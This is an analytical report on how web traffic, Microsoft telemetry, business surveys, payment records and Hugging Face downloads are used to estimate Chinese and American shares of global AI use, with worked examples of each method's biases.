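These country figures are averages over a period that includes the February peak. The worldwide Chinese share halved between February and August, so some of the 11 countries may have been below 20% by the end of the period. Similarweb's sample could also be small in a country like Yemen, and Wang and Siler-Evans couldn't check this because the company doesn't disclose its sampling method.

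Chinese services did better in poorer countries after R1 came out, but the relationship was weak. The correlation between a country's income per person and the Chinese services' share there was −0.25, so income accounts for only about 6% of the variation in that share between countries.

The data stop in August 2025, so the 93% is more than a year old and is not a reliable figure for the current share. On OpenRouter, Chinese models' share of tokens rose from about 16% that month, according to RAND, to over 60% a year later. Their share of web visits may not have risen as much, because agents and price-conscious developers drove much of that change. ChatGPT and the Gemini app each had around a billion users by late 2026, so American chatbots have not lost their audience.

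### Phone apps and other use that websites miss

Similarweb's figures include visits from phone browsers but exclude use of phone apps, API requests, and open-weight models that people run on their own machines. Wang and Siler-Evans think the last omission makes the Chinese share too low, because people can download many Chinese models but not GPT, Claude or Gemini.

The study includes two rough indicators of the size of the app gap. About 15% of Claude's 18.9 million monthly users reached it through a phone app, and about 11% of ChatGPT's revenue in the first half of 2025 came through its apps. The revenue share is a poor measure of app use because about 98% of ChatGPT's users paid nothing.

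Leaving out app use changes a national share only if one country's services depend on apps more than the other's. If American services got as much use through apps as through websites, and Chinese services got three times as much use through apps as through websites, 93 and 6 units of web use would become totals of 186 and 24. The Chinese share would rise from 6% to 11%. To match the American total, Chinese services would need about 30 times as much app use as web use. That is hard to believe for most countries, but less so for China, where the web data may largely miss users of Doubao and other local services.

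App downloads give a rough check on the web traffic figures. By June 2025, DeepSeek accounted for about 9% of the combined downloads of DeepSeek, ChatGPT and Gemini, according to figures that Wang and Siler-Evans cite from Sensor Tower, a firm that tracks app stores. That is fairly close to the Chinese share of web visits.

Downloads are a worse measure of current use than visits. Someone who installs an app and deletes it the next day counts as much as someone who uses it for years. A running total also favours older apps, so it may understate a newcomer's popularity. Download counts also leave out assistants that come with the phone. They could therefore miss many DeepSeek users, because Chinese manufacturers such as Huawei have made it the default chatbot on some widely sold phones, according to ClickOrlando's *DeepSeek's AI gains traction in developing nations, Microsoft report says*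 (2026).

### Microsoft's AI user share

Microsoft tries to count people instead of visits. Its AI user share is the estimated percentage of people aged 15 to 64 in each country who use generative AI. Misra, Wang and colleagues, in *Measuring AI Diffusion*, give the basic formula:

AI user share = share of Microsoft users who use AI × share of people with a computer × mobile scaling factor

Microsoft estimates AI use from telemetry, the usage data that Windows computers send to the company unless their owners opt out. It checks whether each user visited any of 19 AI tools. It excludes people with less than 90 minutes of recorded activity of any kind a month, because they may do most of their computing elsewhere. Anyone who meets that threshold and opens ChatGPT once counts as an AI user (Our World in Data, *Estimated share of working-age adults who use generative AI*, 2026).

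In some countries, especially in Europe, most people opt out. If a country's opt-in rate is below the world average, Microsoft mixes its result with the global one:

adjusted share = w × country's share + (1 − w) × world share, where w = country's opt-in rate ÷ average opt-in rate

This makes the estimates more stable but pulls them towards the world average. A country with heavy AI use and privacy-minded citizens will therefore appear closer to the average than it is.

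Next, Microsoft estimates how many computers the country has. It divides the number of active Windows devices by Windows' share of PCs and tablets, then divides the result by the working-age population. Since many people in rich countries have several devices, Microsoft converts this ratio into a factor:

device factor = 0.1 + 0.9 × (country's ratio − lowest ratio) ÷ (90th-percentile ratio − lowest ratio)

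A country at the 90th percentile gets a factor of 1, as if everyone there had a computer, and the country with the fewest devices gets 0.1.

Finally, Microsoft adds phone users. It multiplies the estimate for computers by the country's ratio of mobile to desktop web traffic, then subtracts the people it expects to have counted on both devices. Microsoft's reports also mention an adjustment for internet access, but the formula has no separate term for it, and access affects the result through the number of devices.

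### Brazil, step by step

The inputs below are invented, but they give a result very close to Microsoft's published figure for Brazil in early 2026, which was 19.1%.

| Step | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| AI users among Windows users who share data | Observed | 26% |
| Mix with a world share of 22%, because 45% opt in, against 60% on average | 0.75 × 26% + 0.25 × 22% | 25% |
| Computers per working-age person | 0.28 Windows devices ÷ 80% Windows share | 0.35 |
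| Device factor, if the lowest ratio is 0.05 and the 90th percentile is 0.95 | 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.30 ÷ 0.90 | 0.40 |
| People who use AI on a computer | 25% × 0.40 | 10% |
| People who use AI on a phone, if mobile and desktop traffic are equal | 10% × 1 | 10% |
| People who use AI on either | 10% + 10% − (10% × 10%) | 19% |

The last two steps matter most. If Brazilians' phone traffic were twice their desktop traffic, the final figure would be 28% instead of 19%. Microsoft takes the phone-to-desktop ratio from general web traffic, so it assumes that people split their AI use between phones and computers as they do the rest of their browsing.

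The estimated overlap is also doubtful. Multiplying 10% by 10% assumes that people who use AI on a computer are no more likely than others to use it on a phone, so only one in ten of them would use both. Misra and colleagues say that the true overlap is probably larger and that this could cause a slight overestimate, but the error might be bigger than that. If half of the computer users also used AI on their phones, the answer would be 15% instead of 19%, and if all of them did, it would be 10%.

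The measure also leaves out AI features inside other software, according to Our World in Data's *Estimated share of working-age population using selected generative AI tools* (2026). It doesn't count an accountant who uses Copilot only inside Excel, or somebody who reads the AI summaries in Google's search results but never opens a chatbot. American companies own most of the popular software of this kind outside China, so leaving it out probably understates how much of the world's AI use is American.

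Companies' own totals suggest that Microsoft's final numbers are more likely to be too low than too high. DataReportal's *Digital 2026* estimated that well over a billion people were using standalone AI tools each month in late 2025. Microsoft's figure for that half-year was 16.3% of working-age people, or about 860 million. Some of the difference is people under 15 or over 64, and companies sometimes count one person with two accounts twice. But Microsoft probably isn't overestimating by much.

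### The latest results

Microsoft's *Global AI Diffusion Q1 2026 Trends and Insights* (2026) put worldwide AI use at 17.8% for the quarter. The United Arab Emirates led with 70.1%, and the United States was 21st with 31.3%. Microsoft published second-quarter results in September.

| | First half of 2025 | Second half of 2025 | First quarter of 2026 | Second quarter of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
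| World | 15.1% | 16.3% | 17.8% | 18.8% |
| United Arab Emirates | 59.4% | 64.0% | 70.1% | 73.3% |
| Singapore | 58.6% | 60.9% | 63.4% | 64.3% |
| South Korea | 25.9% | 30.7% | 37.1% | 40.6% |
| United States | 26.3% | 28.3% | 31.3% | 33.0% |
| India | 14.2% | 15.7% | 17.6% | – |
| China | 15.4% | 16.3% | 16.4% | – |

The second-quarter figures come from news reports, which give different figures for the Emirates. The Thai news site RYT9 (2026) gives 73.3%, while 凤凰网's *微软报告：全球劳动年龄人口AI采用率2026Q2达18.8%，环比增长1%* (2026), the source of the American figure, gives 70.1%. The lower number is probably the first-quarter figure. Jassem's *UAE pulls ahead in global ranking on AI adoption* (2026) describes the Emirates as pulling further ahead of Singapore, which is true only if the figure is 73.3%.

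Rankings can also mislead. The AI user share in the United States rose by 1.7 percentage points in the quarter, compared with 1 point for the world, but the country stayed in 21st place and MediaPost headlined its 2026 article *Microsoft Tracks AI Adoption, U.S. Stalls*.

The published figure for a smaller or poorer country may be a regional average. Microsoft uses one where it has too little data, so it gives 12 West African countries, from Nigeria to Guinea-Bissau, the same 10.1%. These figures therefore can't be used to compare Nigeria with Ghana.

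These averages produce stranger results when Microsoft divides them by internet access to estimate AI use among people who are online. By that measure, Burundi is at 55% and France is at 45%. Burundi's figure is an East African average divided by Burundi's own very low rate of internet access, so it is almost no use for measuring AI use among Burundians. The method makes more sense where Microsoft has enough local data. In Zambia, for example, 12% of working-age people used AI in the first half of 2025, but 34% of those with internet access did.

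### From adoption rates to shares of the world's users

An adoption rate becomes a national share once the analyst takes population into account:

country's share of AI users = country's share of working-age people × (country's AI user share ÷ world's AI user share)

The United States has about 4% of the world's working-age people. In the first quarter of 2026, 31.3% of working-age people in the United States used AI, 1.76 times the global rate of 17.8%, so the country had about 7% of the world's AI users. China has about 18% of the world's working-age people and a usage rate slightly below the global one, so it had about 17% of users.

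American services had 93% of web visits in RAND's data, so most of their visitors must live in other countries.

China's 17% is probably too low. The 19 tools that Microsoft tracks include DeepSeek, Baidu's ERNIE Bot and Alibaba's Tongyi Qianwen, but not Doubao or Kimi. Microsoft also warns that its telemetry covers only part of China. In its figures, China gained 0.1 percentage points in the first quarter of 2026 while the world gained 1.5. The figures also imply that India now has more AI users than China. AI use in China may have stalled, but it seems at least as likely that people there were using apps that Microsoft doesn't track.

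Estimates also depend on the period they cover. Misra and colleagues put China's usage rate at 15.4% in their main table, which averages over months going back to late 2024, but at 20% in their chart of recent months, after DeepSeek's release. At 20%, China had more than 195 million users. Comparing China's rate from the chart with America's from the table would mix different periods.

### DeepSeek's share in each country

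AI user share doesn't show which country's AI people use. Microsoft's *Global AI Adoption in 2025* (2026) separately estimates DeepSeek's market share in each country. This is a minimum for the market share of all Chinese services, because it leaves out the others. If "market share" means the share of AI users, multiplying it by the AI user share gives the percentage of working-age people who use DeepSeek.

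| Country | DeepSeek's market share | AI user share, second half of 2025 | Working-age people using DeepSeek |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | 89% | 16.3% | 14.5% |
| Belarus | 56% | 8.4% | 4.7% |
| Russia | 43% | 8.0% | 3.4% |
| Cuba | 49% | 6.1% | 3.0% |

DeepSeek has about half the market in Belarus and Cuba, but few people in either country use AI. The figures for Russia are especially uncertain because Microsoft has little telemetry there. Microsoft estimates that DeepSeek use is two to four times as high in Africa as in other regions. Its use is low in North America and Europe.

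The estimate that DeepSeek has 89% of the Chinese market is doubtful. If Microsoft used its usual list of tools, it left out Doubao and Kimi, so DeepSeek's real share must be lower. In Africa, the estimate of DeepSeek's share could be too low. Microsoft observes Windows computers and estimates phone use from them, so it could easily miss people who use DeepSeek only because it came with their Huawei phone. Microsoft also competes with DeepSeek and has banned its own employees from using it, though it's unclear which way that would bias the numbers.

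Microsoft and RAND disagree about why people choose DeepSeek. Microsoft gives a lot of credit to DeepSeek's free chatbot. RAND's Wang and Siler-Evans reply, in effect, that the big American chatbots have free versions too. They also looked at language support and embassies' announcements about AI cooperation, and found that neither explained much. They conclude that Chinese models had not been good enough before R1.

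That explains the timing of the surge well, but not why DeepSeek is far more popular in Belarus than in most of Europe, since the model is equally good in both. The obvious difference is access. In Belarus, Russia and Cuba, American services face restrictions or people have trouble getting foreign technology. High DeepSeek shares there are weak evidence that people prefer it to ChatGPT, because many can't easily choose ChatGPT.

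### What one developer can see

AI developers have better data on their own users than Similarweb or Microsoft does, but they can't see anyone else's. Anthropic's Economic Index, a series of reports on how people use Claude, compares countries with a per-capita index:

usage index = country's share of Claude use ÷ country's share of working-age people

A country with 2% of the people and 6% of the use scores 3, and a country that uses Claude in proportion to its population scores 1. The 1.76 calculated above for the United States is a similar ratio, but it counts users of all 19 tools instead of use of one. The index corrects for population, so a high score doesn't mean a large share. A country with 0.1% of the world's people could score 5 and still account for only 0.5% of Claude's use.

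OpenAI has said that South Korea has more paying ChatGPT subscribers than any country except the United States. At the time, South Korea was 18th in Microsoft's ranking. Both can be true because OpenAI counted subscribers, a small minority of ChatGPT's users, while Microsoft estimated the percentage of people who use any AI tool.

One developer's data can't be used to measure national shares of the whole market. In OpenAI's records, a country that uses DeepSeek heavily looks like a country that barely uses AI. China is the extreme case, since neither OpenAI nor Anthropic offers its chatbot there. A single developer's records are much more useful for tracking one product over time, or for comparing countries where that product faces similar competition.

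### Visits, people and borders

Which country is ahead can depend on whether we count visits or users. If a million people in one country open a chatbot every day and ten million in another open one twice a month, the second country has 91% of the combined users but only 40% of the visits. Web traffic gives more weight to heavy users, while Microsoft's measure counts everyone who visits at least once equally.

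In a small country, a few heavy users can distort the traffic figures. Misra and colleagues describe an earlier ranking by ChatGPT visits per internet user, with Brunei, Suriname and St Kitts and Nevis at the top. They suspect a small number of enthusiasts were responsible.

User counts can also mislead when people use several services. Someone who opens ChatGPT 19 times in a month and DeepSeek once is one user of each. Counting users gives the United States and China equal shares of that person's use, while counting visits gives China 5%. In early 2025, visits to American services kept growing while visits to DeepSeek soared, which suggests that many people tried DeepSeek without giving up ChatGPT. User counts therefore tend to overstate a newcomer's share of use. They also can't be added together, because some people use more than one service and would be counted more than once. A billion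 ChatGPT users and a billion Gemini users are fewer than two billion people.

Virtual private networks (VPNs), which route traffic through a server elsewhere, can make users appear to be in the wrong country. OpenAI stopped serving China in July 2024, so someone in Shanghai who wants ChatGPT may connect through Tokyo, and Similarweb may count the visit as Japanese. American services' share of worldwide visits stays the same, because the visit still goes to ChatGPT. But their share inside China looks too low, and Japan seems to use more AI than it does. The same number of misplaced visits would distort Singapore's figures much more than Japan's, because Singapore has far fewer people.

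## Survey firms and people about the AI they use

Traffic data may miss a bank's AI use if the bank buys AI through a private contract, runs an open-weight model on its own servers or uses the AI features in its accounting software. The bank's staff can report this use in a survey if they know about it. Most surveys ask only whether a firm uses AI, so they give adoption rates but don't show which country supplies the AI, and Microsoft's AI user share has the same limit. A few surveys ask whose models firms use, but these are much smaller, and the best known come from investors with money in the companies they rank.

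### Three surveys of whether firms use AI

Every two weeks the US Census Bureau sends its Business Trends and Outlook Survey to about 200,000 firms. These firms come from a panel of 1.2 million, and each gets the questions once every twelve weeks (Willison, 2026, *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*). Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks* lists the results since November 2025, when 17.3% of firms said they used AI. By 1 November 2026 the share was 25.0%.

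Eurostat, the EU's statistics agency, found that 20% of EU firms with at least 10 employees used AI in 2025, up from 13.5% a year earlier, according to Cyprus Mail's *Cyprus firms slow to adopt AI despite steady improvement* (2025). National shares ranged from 5.2% in Romania to 42% in Denmark, as The Brussels Times' *One-fifth of EU businesses use AI technologies* reports. The "2026 edition" of Eurostat's report on AI use has the same 2025 figure for firms, so the data are a year older than the title suggests.

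McKinsey, a consulting firm that sells advice on AI, runs a global online survey. *AI adoption in 2026* (Benaich, 2026) reports that nearly nine in ten respondents said their organisations regularly used AI.

| | US survey | EU survey | McKinsey's survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who answers | About 200,000 firms contacted each round | Firms with 10 or more employees | 1,719 people in 97 countries |
| What counts | AI in any business function | Use of AI technologies, such as software that analyses written language | Regular use in at least one business function |
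| Period | Previous two weeks | 2025 | 4 May to 8 June 2026 |
| Weighting | To represent US employer firms | To represent firms in each country | By each country's share of world GDP |
| Result | 25.0% | 20% | Nearly 90% |

McKinsey's result is so much higher mainly because 36% of its respondents work for organisations with more than $1 billion in annual revenue, and very few of the world's firms are that large. Weighting by GDP corrects the balance between countries, but not between large and small firms within them.

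Adoption rates can also be high where people use AI very little. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia, and found that 69% of firms used AI. The executives themselves used it for an average of 1.5 hours a week.

### How wording and weighting change the answer

Until November 2025 the Census Bureau asked whether firms used AI "in producing goods or services". A furniture maker that used ChatGPT to write its advertisements could truthfully answer no. The Bureau then changed the phrase to "any of its business functions", and the adoption rate jumped from about 10% to 17%, according to the St. Louis Fed's *Measuring AI Adoption among Firms*.

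Weighting firms by size makes almost as large a difference. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, a study of the Census data for November 2025 to January 2026, found that 18% of firms used AI, but that those firms had 32% of employees:

employment-weighted rate = employees of firms that use AI ÷ employees of all firms

| US adoption rate around the end of 2025 | Result |
|---|---|
| AI in producing goods or services, each firm counted once | About 10% |
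| AI in any business function, each firm counted once | 17% to 18% |
| AI in any business function, firms weighted by employees | 32% |

All three rates describe the same country within a few months. The last is higher because it weights firms by their number of employees, and large firms use AI more. In autumn 2026, 40.7% of firms with at least 250 employees used AI, compared with 21.1% of those with five to nine. The last rate doesn't mean that 32% of workers used AI, because a firm with 1,000 employees counts as 1,000 even if only its marketing team uses it.

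The old wording produced at least one false alarm. In September 2025 the investment company Apollo published a chart that appeared to show AI use at large firms falling to about 12%. Willison updated the chart a year later and found that about 40% of firms that size reported using AI under the new wording. Because the wording changed, the two figures can't be used to measure growth, but they show how much AI use the old question missed.

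Wording can also distort comparisons between countries. The Federal Reserve (2026) reports that about 9% of US firms used AI in June 2025, under the old question. Eurostat's figure for that year was 20%, which makes European firms look more than twice as likely to use AI. The US figure was 17.3% by November under the new question, so most of the gap came from the wording. Eurostat also excludes firms with fewer than 10 employees, but this probably matters less, because American firms with 10 to 49 employees use AI at about the national rate and few firms are larger.

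In October 2026 the Census Bureau changed the question again. Following an executive order, it now asks about "Super Intelligence or SI", with a note that this used to be called artificial intelligence. The adoption rate fell from 24.6% to 24.2% and then rose to 25.0%. These changes are well within normal variation, since the rate had fallen by 1.4 points between two surveys early in the year with no change of wording. The share of firms that didn't know whether they used it rose to 13.9%, according to IBTimes UK's *More US Businesses Say They 'Do Not Know' Whether They Use AI* (2026), though nobody has established that the new name caused the rise. If all of those firms were users, the adoption rate would be nearly 40%.

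In the survey that ran from November 2025 to January 2026, firms' plans implied that 22% would be using AI within six months. The rate in July 2026 was just under 22%, which is some evidence that firms' answers reflect actual AI use.

### Surveys of whose models firms use

In mid-2025 Menlo Ventures, which has invested in OpenRouter and has a large stake in Anthropic, surveyed more than 150 technical leaders at start-ups and larger companies. Menlo Ventures (2025) estimated that Anthropic had 32% of the use of AI models in finished products and working systems, OpenAI 25%, Google 20%, Meta's Llama models 9% and DeepSeek 1%.

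*Changing of the guard*, from heise online, reports that open-weight models had 13% of use in the same survey. If Menlo measured both shares the same way, subtracting Llama's 9% leaves 4% for all other open-weight models, including DeepSeek's. Chinese open-weight models would therefore have had roughly 1% to 4% of use.

Menlo's next report put Anthropic at 40% of companies' spending on language models in 2025 and OpenAI at 27%, according to *While Google and OpenAI battle for model dominance, Anthropic is quietly winning*. But a16z, which has invested in OpenAI, put OpenAI's share of spending at about 56% in *Leaders, gainers and unexpected winners in the enterprise AI arms race*. It also found that 78% of the companies surveyed had OpenAI's models in production, compared with 44% for Anthropic's.

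So each investor found that a company it had backed was in the lead. They surveyed different people, so this doesn't prove that either slanted its results. Menlo's sample included start-ups. The a16z sample was 100 chief information officers from the Forbes Global 2000, a list of the world's largest listed companies, according to EMARKETER's *OpenAI leads, Anthropic surges as enterprise AI shifts to multi-model reality*. Even a perfectly random sample of 100 would have a margin of error of about 10 percentage points on Anthropic's 44%.

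The disagreement over which company leads hardly matters for national shares, since both leaders are American. The executives in the a16z survey expected OpenAI, Anthropic and Google to have a combined 89% of the market in 2026, which leaves 11% for all other developers, including Chinese ones. A bigger problem is that both investors collected their answers in 2025, before Chinese models took the lead on OpenRouter. Neither sample can represent firms in China.

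### What payment records add

Payment records are a newer source than surveys and don't depend on anyone's memory. Ramp, which sells corporate cards and expense-management software, publishes a monthly AI Index based on what its customers buy. The index covers more than 85,000 American businesses. A business counts as an adopter if it paid for any AI product that month.

*New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1* (Kharazian, 2026) reports that 56.8% of Ramp's customers paid for AI in October 2026. That is more than twice the Census Bureau's rate, even though Ramp can't see free tools or employees' personal accounts. Ramp acknowledges that its customers are larger than most US firms, grow faster and are keener on technology. Yet the St. Louis Fed's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026) presents Ramp's September figure as "more than half of all businesses", though the Census Bureau found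 about 24% that month.

In October, 44.8% of Ramp's customers paid Anthropic and 40.6% paid OpenAI. These add up to 85.4%, but only 56.8% paid for any AI, so at least 28.6% must have paid both companies. Percentages of customers therefore can't serve as market shares.

Ramp has no direct count of firms that use Chinese models, so its best substitute is the share that pay for model-serving platforms, which offer many developers' models, including Chinese ones. Ramp's *Our latest data on China vs. the American AI Labs* reports that 4.5% of businesses that spend on AI paid for these platforms in January 2026 and 5.8% did in June. The share was 6.1% in July, according to Fortune's *Chinese open source AI is starting to win over U.S. businesses* (2026). It reached 6.4% in August, or 3.6% of all businesses on Ramp.

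Bloomberg's report that Chinese models handled about 60% of US companies' tokens on OpenRouter also covers July. Both figures can be right because the firms on these platforms are very heavy users. In June their median spending on AI was $248 per employee, 23 times the figure for all AI-spending businesses. Suppose that 94 of 100 firms each use one unit of AI, all of it American, and that the other six use 100 units each, 60% of it Chinese. Chinese models would then have 360 of 694 units, or 52% of use, though only 6% of firms used them.

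Those heavy users haven't abandoned American developers either. In June, 96.4% of them also paid OpenAI, Anthropic or both.

Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 2* argues that true adoption of open models is probably lower than 6.4%, because the platforms sell closed models too. But the measure misses firms that use DeepSeek through Amazon's cloud, download the weights for free or buy software that includes a Chinese model, and it isn't clear which error is larger.

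### Where the 80% claim came from

Many articles repeat the claim that about 80% of American AI start-ups use Chinese open models. It comes from Martin Casado, a partner at a16z, who told The Economist in August 2025, when speaking about entrepreneurs who pitch to the firm, "I'd say there's an 80% chance they're using a Chinese open-source model."

Casado later clarified that his 80% figure covered only start-ups using open models. If a quarter of the founders who pitched were using open models, about 20% of all who pitched were using Chinese ones.

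Gradient Flow's *80% of AI Startups Are Built on Chinese Models* repeats the claim without its original limits. It attributes to a16z's partners an estimate that nearly 80% of new AI start-ups build on Chinese open models. But Casado was describing only founders who used open models and wanted money from one investor. He gave the estimate off the cuff, without a sample or questionnaire.

Casado may well have been right about the group he had in mind. Sourcegraph, which makes coding tools, found that every competitive open coding model it tested traced back to a Chinese lab, according to a16z's *From Code Search to AI Agents* (2026). A start-up that had already decided to use an open model for coding would probably have picked a Chinese one. But a16z has a reason to stress this finding, because it blames fear of regulation for the decline of American open models and wants lighter rules.

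### Why firms may not know, or not tell

In the US, 13.9% of firms don't know whether they use AI, so many more must be unable to name the developer of every model they use. A company that buys a customer service chatbot knows its brand but may not know which models it runs on. The supplier may have adapted a Chinese model and renamed it, or may send easy questions to one model and hard ones to another. It can also change either arrangement without telling anyone. This is less of a problem in surveys of people, such as China's official survey of internet users, because someone who opens Doubao or ChatGPT can usually name the app.

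Firms that know which model they use may prefer not to say. TechBriefly's *Anthropic overtakes OpenAI in enterprise AI market* (2025) reports that Menlo found Western businesses wary of Chinese models. A supplier with wary customers has little reason to advertise that its product runs on Qwen, and permissive licences such as DeepSeek's don't require suppliers to tell users.

Respondents can also mislead by accident. A firm that runs DeepSeek's weights on its own servers could honestly say that it has no Chinese supplier, since it pays no Chinese company and sends no data to one. All of these problems lower the measured Chinese share, so supplier surveys outside China probably give a figure closer to a minimum than a best estimate.

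### What a better survey would ask

A survey that could support national shares would need to ask each firm:

- Which AI products did you use in the last two weeks, including AI features inside other software?
- Which company developed the model behind each product? If the supplier adapted another company's model, whose was it?
- Which company runs the model, and in which country?
- How much did you spend on each product, and roughly how many requests did you send to it?
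- How many of your employees used it?

The answers on spending and requests matter most, because without them a firm that tried Kimi once counts as much as one that runs its whole business on it. "Don't know" should be a separate answer, so that analysts can calculate a minimum and maximum share for each country instead of assuming those firms use American models.

Statistical offices would have to use the same questions in every country, including China, and publish results weighted by firm, by employee and by spending. They should also survey software suppliers, who know which models their products use, and promise to keep their answers confidential.

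The Census Bureau could do part of this through its existing surveys. Foundation for American Innovation's *Comments on revision to the Annual Integrated Economic Survey* urges it to add a question on AI spending to a yearly survey of American businesses. In September 2026 the Bureau also invited comments on new AI questions for the survey it runs every two weeks, according to Learn Laws' *Census Bureau Seeks Public Input on Expanded Business Survey* (2026). A spending total would be an improvement, but it would combine spending on American and Chinese models unless the Bureau also asked who developed them.

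## Track downloads and adaptations of open-weight models

A company that downloads an open-weight model can run it on its own machines for years without contacting the developer again. This use doesn't show up in revenue, traffic or token counts, and the developer can't tell whether the company ever ran the model.

Researchers therefore look for indirect signs of use. They count how often people download each model, how many new models developers build from it, and how often papers and code mention it. Most of the data come from Hugging Face. By these counts China is ahead of the United States, although the size of the lead depends heavily on the method.

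### What Hugging Face counts as a download

Hugging Face's *Models Download Stats* explains that the site counts every request for a particular file in a model's folder as a download. By default this is config.json, a short file that describes the model's design. A HEAD request, which fetches details of the file but not its contents, also counts, so a program can add to the total without copying any of the model's parameters. For GGUF, a format that people often use to run models on their own computers, every file counts, so someone who copies a folder with ten GGUF files adds ten downloads.

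The totals aren't stable either. Users in the forum thread *downloadsAllTime decreasing day-over-day for multiple public models* reported that some models' all-time counts had fallen, so an analyst who subtracts yesterday's total from today's may get a negative number of downloads.

Hugging Face doesn't publish downloads by the user's region, according to a reply on Interconnects, a newsletter about open models. National download shares are therefore based on the developer's country. A million downloads of a Chinese model would count toward China's share even if they all came from American users.

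### The MIT and Hugging Face study

The most careful study is *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025), by researchers from MIT, Hugging Face and several other institutions. They used Hugging Face's internal logs to analyse 2.2 billion downloads of 851,000 models from June 2020 to August 2025. They counted at most one download per user per day and dropped models with fewer than 200 downloads in total. The remaining models accounted for 97.6% of all downloads.

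Download counts also include old models that software keeps loading automatically. For example, vLLM, a program for running models, downloads the small model OPT-125M whenever its developers test their code, though hardly anyone uses it for anything else. To reduce this problem, the team counted a download only if the model was less than a year old at the time.

The researchers looked up each organisation's headquarters by hand and assigned its models to that country. They left individuals unassigned to protect their privacy, and put groups with no clear home country in an "international/online" category.

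| Developer's country or category | Share of downloads, models created August 2024 to August 2025 |
|---|---|
| Unaffiliated users | 33.8% |
| International or online groups | 23.8% |
| China | 17.1% |
| United States | 15.8% |
| United Kingdom | 3.6% |
| India | 3.4% |

China passed the United States in downloads for the first time, and DeepSeek and Qwen alone had 14% of all downloads. But China's lead was only 1.3 percentage points, and nearly 58% of downloads were not attributed to any country.

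Some of the downloads not assigned to a country are of models made by Chinese or American companies. Groups such as lmstudio-community convert other developers' models into formats that are easier to run. Lmstudio-community tops the accompanying list of developers with 16.4% of downloads, so the table seems to credit downloads of converted copies to these groups and not to the original developers. If 60% of lmstudio-community's downloads were of American models and 40% of Chinese ones, crediting the original developers would put the United States ahead by 25.6% to 23.7%, while the opposite split would widen China's lead.

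The table also starts just too late to include Llama 3.1, which Meta released in July 2024, but it does include Qwen 2.5, which Alibaba released that September. One of the Llama 3.1 models later became one of the most downloaded language models. The study is therefore good evidence that Chinese developers had caught up by 2025, but weak evidence that they were ahead.

### The lead in newer counts

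Later counts show a much clearer Chinese lead. The ATOM Project, which campaigns for more investment in American open models, tracks about 1,500 of the main language models. *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) found that Chinese models passed American ones in total downloads in late July 2025. By March 2026, Chinese models had 1.15 billion downloads, American models 723 million and European models 163 million.

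| Count | China | United States | No country |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longpre and colleagues, models created August 2024 to August 2025 | 17.1% | 15.8% | 58% |
| The same project's public data, downloads in 2025 | 44.2% | 27.9% | 21% |
| ATOM, all downloads from November 2023 to March 2026 | 56% | 35% | None |
| ATOM, downloads from March 2025 to March 2026 only | 62% | 32% | None |

The second row comes from The Decoder, a news site. Like the first row, it covers only models up to a year old, but it uses Hugging Face's public totals, which include repeated downloads by the same user. That is probably the main reason China's share is more than twice that in the first row, though the periods also differ. ATOM's shares are higher still, partly because it tracks only selected developers, all of which are assigned to a country.

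The rows differ much less if we compare only the two countries. China then has 52% of their combined downloads in the first row, 61% in the second and third, and 66% in the last.

Mixing different download counts can produce implausible results. Hugging Face (2026) reported in its spring review that Chinese models had 41% of downloads in the past year and that about half of all downloads have no clear country. If both figures described the same downloads, only about 9% would be left for the United States and all other countries. The second figure probably comes from the study's data and the first from a different count.

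Lambert and Brand removed unusual spikes from ATOM's count up to 10 July 2025, but not from August onwards. China took the lead at almost exactly the point where the method changed, and nearly all of its lead of 428 million built up afterwards. Automated spikes could account for some of that lead, but are unlikely to account for most of it, because China's share of newly adapted models rose over the same period.

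By August 2026 the project had put its data on a dashboard that it updates daily, according to Interconnects' *Introducing our Artifacts Hub and Adoption Dashboard*.

### Three billion downloads, or two

That same month Alibaba announced that its Qwen models had passed 3 billion downloads. Fortune (2026) compared this with 418 million for Google and 227 million for Meta, but Alibaba's figure covers every site where people can download Qwen, while the other two cover only Hugging Face. *Alibaba's Qwen becomes world's most downloaded open AI model* (2026), published by the Chinese trade promotion body CCPIT, puts Qwen's downloads on Hugging Face at about 2.045 billion in 2026. That is about three times the combined total for Google and Meta, whereas using the 3 billion figure would make it nearly five times.

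The largest site missing from Hugging Face's figures is ModelScope, a Chinese platform for sharing models. If Alibaba's count of 3 billion Qwen downloads covers about the same period as Hugging Face's 2.045 billion, nearly a third of Qwen's downloads came from outside Hugging Face. The periods may differ, because Fortune describes the 3 billion as a six-month figure and CCPIT describes it as cumulative. Either way, Hugging Face's figures leave out many downloads of Chinese models, probably including a large part of those in China.

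### Small models dominate the count

Models with fewer than 10 billion parameters account for about three-quarters of the downloads that ATOM tracks. Small models are cheap to run, and programmers like to use them in automated tests. In February 2026, six small Qwen models had 32.9 million downloads, slightly more than all the models of OpenAI, Nvidia, Mistral, Moonshot, MiniMax and Z.ai combined.

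The choice of which small models to include can also change national shares. Friedman, in *Reading Hugging Face's Download Distribution as a Signal About Compute Markets*, looked at the 3,000 most downloaded models in July 2026. The top one, all-MiniLM-L6-v2, had 9.1% of the downloads. It turns sentences into lists of numbers so that software can search them by meaning, but it can't hold a conversation. ATOM excludes such models, while Longpre and colleagues include them.

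Lambert and Brand try to correct for size with what they call the Relative Adoption Metric (RAM):

RAM = a model's downloads t days after release ÷ downloads of the 10th-ranked model of similar size at the same age

Among models with 1 to 5 billion parameters, the 10th-ranked model had 500,000 downloads after 30 days. Qwen3.5-4B had 2.4 million, 4.8 times as many, so its RAM was 4.8. OpenAI's much larger gpt-oss-120b had a RAM of about 20 after 180 days, while DeepSeek V3.2 stayed below 1. Some American models are therefore very popular for their size, which the national totals don't show. But RAM scores can't be added up into national shares, because each one compares a model only with others of similar size.

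### Equal downloads, unequal use

On 23 May 2026, Microsoft's Florence-2-base had 11.8 million downloads and Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 had 11.7 million. Florence-2-base has under a billion parameters and can run on a laptop. Kimi K2.5 is in ATOM's largest size class, over 250 billion parameters, so most people use it through a company that runs it for them.

Suppose a small American model and a large Chinese one each have 100,000 downloads in a month.

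| | Small American model | Large Chinese model |
|---|---|---|
| Downloads by automated tests | 95,000 | 99,990 |
| Downloads by people who run it themselves | 5,000 | 0 |
| Downloads by inference providers | 0 | 10 |
| Requests per person or provider | 200 | 100 million |
| Total requests | 1 million | 1 billion |

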